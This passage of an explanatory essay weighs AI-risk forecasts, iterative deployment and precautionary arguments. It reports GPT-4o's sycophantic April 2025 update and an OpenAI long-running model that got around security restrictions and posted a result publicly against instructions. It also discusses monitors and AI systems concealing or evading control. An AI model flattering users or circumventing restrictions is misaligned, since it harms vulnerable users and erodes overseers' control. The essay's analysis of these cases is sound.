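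Mixing rare events with common ones can also hide a forecaster's skill at predicting the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test where half the questions are coin-flips and the other half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin-flips gets a Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but is moderately good at the coin-flips gets about 0.1. Examiners should therefore score rare events separately. They also have to choose the questions in advance. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that testing people only on cases where something extreme happened encourages them to predict extremes.

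Even a perfect test would leave a more serious difficulty. Someone who showed skill on thousands of questions about earthquakes, epidemics and coups would have shown that they can tell a one-in-100 chance from a one-in-10,000 chance when there are past cases to learn from. Nobody knows whether that skill carries over to AI catastrophe, which has no past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with their alien example, in which a brilliant record of forecasting elections would not make a forecast of an alien landing credible. Their argument about transfer seems much stronger than their argument about sample size, and it doesn't depend on the figure of a trillion.

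Forecasts for 2100 also take too long to score. The tournament therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, defend the method and argue that even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be massive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it depends on effort bringing forecasters closer to the truth, which is doubtful when they have little evidence to study. Forecasters might also simply start from the last tournament's published medians. In the 2022 tournament, those who best predicted the others' views gave lower estimates of extinction. This suggests that the risk may be lower, but people who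 are good at predicting what others think about AI may not be good at predicting what AI will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor do think forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or effects on employment, are useful, because these events happen often enough to give forecasters a track record. The problem with these forecasts is vague or diluted definitions. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The two agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

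### Why the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI catastrophe are inflated. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and it is reasonable to fear something that powerful. Within the AI safety community, they say, a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. A few elections would expose forecasters who favoured one party, but there are no results to correct a bias about extinction.

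The tournament provides some evidence for this. About 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. But these figures don't show whether the experts' views came before or after their involvement in such groups, since some people join because they have already weighed the arguments and found them persuasive.

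Narayanan and Kapoor also give a weaker reason. They argue that because the logarithmic score penalizes a mistaken 0% so heavily, an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of their range. More exactly, as they say in a footnote, the best report is the mean of the range, which can be well above the median. But the mean is the right number for most decisions, so reporting it does not inflate the risk. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should treat it as about 1% when deciding how much to pay for insurance.

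They worry most about governments multiplying these probabilities by the size of the harm. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which would seem to justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development. If the loss also includes everyone who might have lived in the future, even a very small probability outweighs every other concern. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell is too much to risk.

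The comparison with Pascal's wager fits people who would act however small the probability was, but not Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is the likely result of building superintelligence. It also doesn't fit *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, which argues that precautions are justified by a 1% chance of building, within a decade, a technology humanity might not survive. People insure their houses against smaller risks. Narayanan and Kapoor can still answer that nobody has shown the figure to be 1% rather than 0.01%, but that objection is about evidence and doesn't depend on the comparison with Pascal.

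### Replies, and the burden of proof

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends putting numbers on such events. Molly Hickman worked for Metaculus when she wrote it and had earlier worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. She first argues that everyone makes claims about the future anyway, and that words are worse than numbers for making them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write of policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will take "negligible" to mean very different things. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that people misunderstand numbers too. Their example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

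Hickman also thinks that stating probabilities helps show what would change people's minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Both would be more concerned if AI helped someone shut down the US power grid for a day. The worrier, who gives such an attack an 80% chance, would raise their estimate of catastrophe only to 10.2%. The sceptic, who gives it a 1% chance, would raise theirs to one in a thousand. But the sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, implies an overall chance of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original figure. This error helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have spotted it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" and then "somewhat less unlikely".

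Evidence from geopolitical forecasting suggests that numerical probabilities carry real information. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the effect of rounding analysts' forecasts into a few broad categories or turning them into phrases. Accuracy fell, and it fell most for the best forecasters. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which was interested in predicting mass atrocities, that precision helped especially with very rare events. But events of these kinds had happened before, so the finding is a stronger reply to the general charge of false precision than to the charge about AI.

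Hickman's example of a successful forecast has the same limit. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at about 70% by 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, so they would not dispute this example.

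Several readers raised a different objection, that if the estimates are so unreliable, no one can use them to show that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and they promise to argue for this in a later essay. One reader asked how they could know that, and wanted policies that would help on balance whether the risk is high or negligible.

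They answer, in a footnote on why forecasters might underestimate the risk, that the burden of proof is unequal. People who cite high estimates to argue that governments should limit freedom have to justify those estimates and deal with their possible biases. Nobody is asking governments to restrict anyone because the estimates are low. If that ever happened, they say, low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny.

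This is a reasonable rule about who has to persuade whom before a government uses force. But it is not evidence that the risk is low, and a risk that nobody can estimate may still be large. People who believe that developers are endangering them without their consent will also reject the rule's assumption that building AI is the default and needs no defence. Nor does the rule support the claim that restrictions would raise the risk. That claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard it needs past cases, a theory or a track record.

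## The case for building AI and learning from experiments

If nobody has the past cases or tested theory needed to estimate the danger of AI, one response is to build systems and collect the evidence. People who favor this approach don't have to forecast where AI will end up, but they must assume that faults will appear in systems too limited to cause harm that people cannot undo or stop once they notice it.

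### Why safety theory might have to wait

Ben Goertzel, who builds AGI systems, made the case at length in a 2010 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He was replying to the Singularity Institute, which he still advised at the time and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He rejected what he called its "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. People who believed this had filled the comments on his blog, and some hoped his own project would fail.

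Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he had found no careful argument that it was likely to, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

- Most possible minds would be unfriendly to humans.
- Human values are fragile, so a roughly human-like set of values would soon drift into something that disregards people.
- A *hard takeoff*, in which an AGI rewrites itself and massively increases its intelligence, is fairly likely.
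- A hard takeoff would go badly unless it began from a provably friendly design.

He found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the others.

He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. It would rest on assumptions about physics, which physicists revise, and nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic computing power has to be somewhat unpredictable. If he is right, the proof will never arrive, and he thought delay would lead to deaths that AGI could prevent by helping to cure diseases.

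Goertzel's alternative was to build early-stage AGIs, such as "artificial toddlers" and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide, knowing much more, whether to build superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. This plan depends on people being able to pause, yet he wrote in the same essay that "the race is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress."

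Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, argued in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012) that people can't know how to make an AGI safe until they know how to build one. The dialogue was with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. In his view, the goals of such a system change with its experience, so its designer cannot fix them in advance. He thought its behavior would depend mainly on its education, and that people would learn how to educate it mostly "by interacting with baby AGIs".

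Muehlhauser asked whether Wang would apply this rule to everything, and whether people should try to make bird flu deadlier because more research always brings more safety. Wang did not address the comparison, but answered that nobody had the evidence or arguments to justify asking others to slow their research down. Muehlhauser also argued that an advanced AI would have a reason to protect its final goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. And some safety problems, such as working out what people want, can be studied without an AGI.

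Wang was right about education at least, since developers now shape language models largely through examples and feedback, which is closer to educating them than to writing down a goal. But he also said that education could not guarantee safety. As a reader commented under the dialogue, that is a reason to doubt that safety research can succeed, but not a reason to keep building AI.

### Turbojets, and trial without error

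Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, prefers a comparison with aviation. In remarks to the BBC that TechSpot reported in 2023, he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expected the same of AI, according to Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?*

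He developed the comparison in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. Nobody, he said, would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it and hope that it didn't blow up. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise and, for airliners, took decades of refinement. TIME's editors noted that this process of trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

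The editors' note points to a weakness in the aviation analogy. A plane crash kills a limited number of people, and investigators survive to find the cause and manufacturers to correct it. The history of aviation therefore supports building AI and learning from experiments only if AI's failures are limited in the same way. LeCun thinks they will be, because engineers can hard-wire objectives and guardrails that a system cannot violate. He also said that nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system, so his confidence in these guardrails is itself a prediction about an unbuilt technology. He still rejected fears of extinction in May 2026, after leaving Meta, calling them wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

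The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already given a general theory of learning from failure in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He saw two basic ways to manage risk, "trial and error, and trial without error" (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*). He called the second *anticipation*, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. A passage quoted in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) gives the example of forbidding the sale of certain drugs. Wildavsky thought resilience, which for him included learning from errors, usually worked better, because taking risks teaches people how to be safer and avoiding change is risky too.

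Wildavsky made an exception for situations in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that in such a situation "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". After the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky did not put nuclear power in this class. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter of April 1979, he argued that the accident did not refute his view that refusing all risk is the greatest risk. Anyone who uses his theory to defend building AI still has to show that people could recover from its errors.

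### How Anthropic and OpenAI adopted the view

Unlike LeCun, the companies that rely most openly on building and learning accept that AI could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well, but it also defends experiments. It says there are too many possible systems, failures and remedies to explore "from the armchair alone", and that people who try may fixate on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

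That is a reason to experiment, but researchers could experiment on small models. Anthropic argued that they also need the most capable ones, because large models differ in kind from small ones and the most serious problems may arise only in models with near-human abilities. Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic admitted that such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It also has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells large models, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

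Anthropic also described a case in which the method would mislead people. In its "pessimistic scenarios", nobody can control a system broadly more intelligent than humans, and these scenarios "might look like optimistic scenarios up until very powerful AI systems are created." Anthropic concluded that developers should assume they may be in such a scenario unless they have sufficient evidence that they are not. The 2023 text was still on Anthropic's website in August 2026.

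OpenAI calls its version *iterative deployment*, which means releasing systems in steps and learning from each how to make the next one safe. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued for a gradual transition, with rapid learning from each release while the stakes are fairly low. Its 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, explains that the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which people could only practise for. It now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." It added that lessons from earlier models are useful "but not definitive" for later ones.

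OpenAI cited its 2019 decision not to release the language model GPT-2 at first as an example of its former thinking. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that OpenAI was rewriting history. He said the company had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought the new statement favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI seems to have softened the passage. A version quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* called the earlier caution "disproportionate". The statement now uses "outsized" and presents such caution as a source of safety lessons.

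OpenAI has since moved closer to Goertzel's plan. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and said that experiments could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Iterative deployment has five steps: release a system, observe a fault, find its cause, correct it, and use the lesson in later releases. OpenAI went through all five with an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable, and described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

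| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April 2025 | Released the update |
| 27 April | Judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions that night |
| 28–29 April | Returned users to an earlier version |
| August 2025 | Made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results, and later said this decision was wrong.

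The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up an internal channel to discuss its sycophancy. A researcher had identified the general danger in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, so this fault could be discovered without releasing the model. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

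Users complained of absurd flattery as soon as the update was out. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal (a score used in training to make some responses more likely) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Theorists could have warned about sycophancy in general, but they could hardly have predicted the effect of this particular combination. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that behaviour problems could block future launches.

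OpenAI started the rollback three days after the rollout ended, which is fast. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it went back to a version from March that was also sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5 replaced it as the default only in August. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after some paying users asked for it back, as the company recalled when it announced the model's retirement (OpenAI, 2026). By the time of that announcement, company officials had said internally that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

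The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Not all of the cases involve the April update, and they don't prove that ChatGPT caused each crisis. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could not tell how widespread the problem was. Within days, it corrected the flattery that annoyed people, but it took months to correct the milder sycophancy that many users liked.

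### Conditions for trial and error

Trial and error works only if faults are visible, limited in the harm they do, and correctable. They also have to appear before the dangerous system does, and people have to act on them in time.

Rare faults can affect many people but are hard to see in a small trial. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though ChatGPT did not necessarily cause them. If a fault harms 0.07% of users, a trial with 1,000 random users has about an even chance of harming no one and so missing the fault (0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5). With 10,000 users, that chance falls to about one in a thousand, and the trial harms about seven people. Releasing in stages can therefore reveal a rare fault while harming far fewer people than a full release would, provided the developer knows what to look for.

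OpenAI came closer to this. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model found ways around security restrictions, and OpenAI's tests had not predicted this behavior. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, improved the training, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

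Even here, OpenAI could not undo everything. The model had posted a research result on a public site, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The leak was harmless because the method only made a small language model quicker to train. If the method had been a recipe for a weapon, closing the post would not have helped.

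Acting in time also depends on incentives. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told OpenAI's staff that they faced the greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. A company in that position may be slow to fix a fault even after finding and understanding it.

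### The objection that there is only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that learning from experiments fails where it matters most. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky argued that people will not get the century and the "unlimited retries" that science usually allows, though he did not claim that alignment is impossible. At some point people will run, for the first time, a system capable of killing everyone if its goals are wrong. He calls this the "first critical try". If it fails, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

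Experience with weaker systems may not prepare people for this attempt. A weak system with harmful goals cannot take over, so it may have no reason to try, and its good behaviour is poor evidence about what it would do if it could succeed. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years and fit an antenna to receive software updates, but if the antenna fails after launch, they can neither update the probe nor reach it to make repairs. Similarly, developers can correct an AI only as long as it lets them.

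MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* makes a related objection to the appeal to science. It argues that if people think an experiment is likely to kill everyone, "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway," and that a company that says it might cause extinction should have to show that it won't.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has replied that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. People may have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but it does not follow that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, Christiano writes that "we will be able to learn a lot about alignment from experiments". Goertzel replied in 2010 that he thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until an AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and that he expected progress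 up to that level to be somewhat gradual. On this view, systems will try to evade control while they are still bad at it, and people will see small failures before large ones.

OpenAI's long-running model fits this prediction well. It got around restrictions while the stakes were low, and in one case its comments to the user and its recorded reasoning both openly acknowledged this. That is much better than no warning. But a more capable system might conceal the same behaviour, so the reply depends on whether lessons from one system apply to the next.

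Gradual progress also has to be slow enough for people to respond. The MIRI essay points out that "continuous" progress can still be very fast. It also says OpenAI predicts that centuries of change will fit into a few years, but OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would *start* within a few years. Still, the distinction between continuous and slow is important. OpenAI took more than four months to replace the sycophantic March version of GPT-4o as the default. If it takes four months to correct a fault, systems will by then be about 1.3 times as capable as the faulty one if some measure of capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

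## The case for preparing early because foresight is limited

If AI systems can become much more capable in the time it takes to correct a fault, people have a reason to start work before they see the fault. But they would be preparing for something nobody can yet describe. Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander argued over what to conclude from this in the spring of 2023.

### Cowen's argument for going ahead

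Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on his blog, Marginal Revolution, on 27 March 2023. The Free Press reprinted it in May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He wrote that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. He thought people could imperfectly foresee the short-term effects of such technologies, but that nobody was good at foreseeing anything later.

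He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future". He thought clever people talk themselves into fear because destroying things is easier than creating them. This makes a story of destruction easy to tell, while nobody can say in advance how the parts of a good future would fit together.

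Cowen concluded that "we should take the plunge" with AI. He imagined a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that the world is leaving its long period of stability anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do about AI and might as well get its benefits. He added that AI might help with other existential risks, and that if Americans waited, they might get a Chinese version of the alignment problem. He saw no prospect of an international agreement. He still favoured alignment research and had funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

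### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason from "we have no idea what will happen" to "therefore, it'll be fine". Alexander put the chance of human extinction by AI at 33%, so he too thought things would probably turn out fine, but he objected to the inference. He said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three and tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

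Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely threaten to kill everyone, so the estimated chance that AI will do so should stay very low until there is strong evidence. Alexander replied that nobody has a base rate for alien starships, or for AI above human level, because neither has arrived before. The estimated risk is about 0% if one counts a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, but about 100% if one counts the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species succeeded an older one, which then died out.

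Neither count is good evidence. Fossils suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for hundreds of thousands of years, so the claim that *Homo erectus* wiped out *Homo habilis* is a guess. The inventions are a biased sample, because if one of them had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count. Even if the sample were unbiased, it wouldn't show that the risk per invention is tiny. If each of a hundred inventions had carried a 3% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving them all (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

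Or Cowen may have meant that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. If they kill everyone in one of a hundred such possibilities, the risk seems to be 1%, and thinking of another hundred halves it. Alexander objected that the possibilities aren't equally likely or equally specific. Cowen was right that any detailed story about the future is improbable, but many different stories end in extinction. If 300 of a thousand equally likely futures end that way, each has a 0.1% chance of happening, but the risk of extinction is 30%.

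Finally, Alexander considered a rule that treats anything unproven as impossible. He compared this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't, either. He argued that without proof, people have to make their best guess, usually from base rates. For example, an untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most things don't.

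These replies succeed against the arguments they address. Alexander was less careful when he added that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. The probability depends on how one divides the possibilities. If they are extinction and survival, extinction gets 50%, but if they are extinction, stagnation and prosperity, it gets 33%. Alexander had just pointed out the same mistake in counting the aliens' motives. His better point was that Cowen hadn't said what "distant" meant. "Distant" could describe a 33% chance or a 1% chance, and those call for different policies.

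### What stopping would cost

Alexander did not answer Cowen's strongest argument, that the effects of stopping AI are unknown too. A country that halts AI may lose a cure for a disease, or leave the technology to a worse government, and nobody can foresee those losses any better than they can foresee a catastrophe. Cowen was comparing stopping with going ahead, and never said that AI would be fine *because* its effects are unknown.

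The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general objection of this kind in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under a strong precautionary principle, governments must avoid any course that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein argued that this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. If regulators hold back a drug until they are sure it is safe, for example, patients may die of the disease it treats. He thought the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

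Some people who worry about AI accept this. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2017 that if nobody built AI for 100 or 200 years, he would be very worried about whether civilization would survive, according to AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*.

Past caution has caused harm. Earlier in March 2023, Alexander quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization* on the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They felt certain they were saving the world from meltdowns and the spread of nuclear weapons. But where their campaigns succeeded, utilities often burned coal instead, which killed people through air pollution and warmed the climate.

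All this is a good reason to consider the harm delay could do, but it doesn't show that delay would be as harmful as going ahead. Governments that turned away from nuclear power can still build reactors, although they can't bring back the people who died from the pollution. Extinction couldn't be reversed at all. Sunstein himself made an exception for catastrophes. He thought that when people can't assign probabilities, it may be reasonable to rule out the worst outcome if that doesn't mean giving up too much. For AI, that depends on how long a proposed delay would last. Amodei was talking about a century or more, and a delay of a few years would expose people to far less danger from other causes.

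Cowen's essay also departs from radical agnosticism by making predictions about the medium term, which he had said nobody can make. He expected the good from AI to "considerably outweigh the bad", thought it might prolong American dominance, and was confident that countries could not cooperate to slow it down.

### Cowen asks for a model

Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that he and Cowen had each replied once more, partly over whether he had misunderstood the original essay. In April 2023, Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that he had asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper that used a formal model to show that the risk from AGI is fairly high. He took its answer to mean that there was none. If the chance of catastrophe were even 30%, he wrote, "surely some kind of modeled demonstration" should be possible. He added that the lack of one didn't make the claims wrong.

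In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen made the same request of the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans and put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology has many formal models and asked why Hendrycks didn't build one before reaching such an extreme conclusion.

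Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed in a comment that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to put their arguments into formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case. But he doubted a formal model would add much. He wanted to establish as a credible scientific hypothesis that AI systems might seek power against their makers' wishes. He thought anyone who found the hypothesis credible would want it investigated, whether they gave it a 10% or a 90% chance of being true.

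Ngo's answer is enough to justify research, which is cheap, but not a ban, because the case for a ban could depend on whether the probability is 10% or 90%. Cowen's request for a model is reasonable when somebody claims 80%. But it fits poorly with his essay, because if nobody can foresee these futures, a model in a journal can't predict them either. He also didn't offer a model of what would happen if people went ahead with AI.

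Cowen has kept to his view. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that people worried about AI risk needed a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. In another interview, quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world.

### Bengio and the two meanings of caution

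Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In May 2023 he told the Financial Times that disagreement among experts means nobody knows whether AI is dangerous. "And if we don't know, it means we must act to protect ourselves," he said, in remarks that AI Impacts collected.

Taken alone, this proves too much, since people disagree about the dangers of all sorts of harmless things. It needs the further premises that the harm could be enormous and that there is a believable way for it to happen. Bengio tried to supply both in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

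- *A*: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: given *A*, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: given *A*, someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: given *A* and either *B* or *C*, existing defences protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

*P*(*A*) × [1 − (1 − *P*(*B*))(1 − *P*(*C*))] × (1 − *P*(*D*)).

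Suppose a pessimist chooses 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 and gets about 5%, while an optimist chooses 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.98 and gets about 0.2%. Bengio advises people who don't know the right values to average the product over the values they consider possible. Someone who can't decide between the pessimist and the optimist should therefore use about 2.6%, which is about half the pessimist's figure but more than ten times the optimist's. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody has good grounds for any of the inputs. If so, the objection applies to the optimist's inputs as well.

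Bengio thinks scientists go wrong here because they carry a habit from research into decisions. Being slow to announce an effect helps a scientist avoid a false claim, but a government that is equally slow to prepare may be caught out. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* gives an example from 1939, when the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard discussed whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi gave it about a 10% chance. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play this possibility down, while he himself thought it was to assume that the reaction would work and take precautions.

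Not everyone who demands firmer evidence is making this mistake. In a comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a reader defended what they called conservative epistemology. The reader argued that worried people tend to assume sceptical researchers believe in a 10% risk and respond to it foolishly, when these researchers actually have a stricter standard for what deserves belief. That is a fair description of some of them, but they still have to decide what to do in the meantime, including whether to build the technology.

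### Why waiting for a clear signal may not work

People who don't want to prepare yet often say they will start when AI gets close, as the neuroscientist in Gates's interviews did. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no evidence will convince everyone that general AI is close.

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. In five out of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when they were coughing. Each student tried to look calm, saw the others looking calm and concluded that there was no emergency. A fire alarm solves this problem by making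 it publicly known that people can leave without looking foolish. It works even though, in Yudkowsky's view, an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that any signs of approaching general AI will be open to dispute. Few people know how to build a new technology, and even they can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Researchers also judge the distance to general AI by how hard their present work feels, and it will feel hard until the end because experts are hired to work on problems that are still difficult.

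Later events mostly support him. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that general AI was imminent, and AI systems passed all of these without general agreement that it was. But a signal can be useful without convincing everyone. In 2018 Bengio thought catastrophic scenarios were "not compatible with how we build AI right now." Within months of ChatGPT's release, he had cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years and signed the open letter calling for a pause.

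When Yudkowsky's essay came out, a reader on the site MetaFilter raised a different objection: AI had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. If no sign can show that AI is near, the case for starting work was as good in 1960 as in 2017, and most work done in 1960 would have been useless by now. So the argument can't be used to decide how much to spend, or when. But it is fair to ask people who prefer to wait for a schedule, as Yudkowsky did. He asked which work should start how long before general AI arrives, and how they would know that the time had come.

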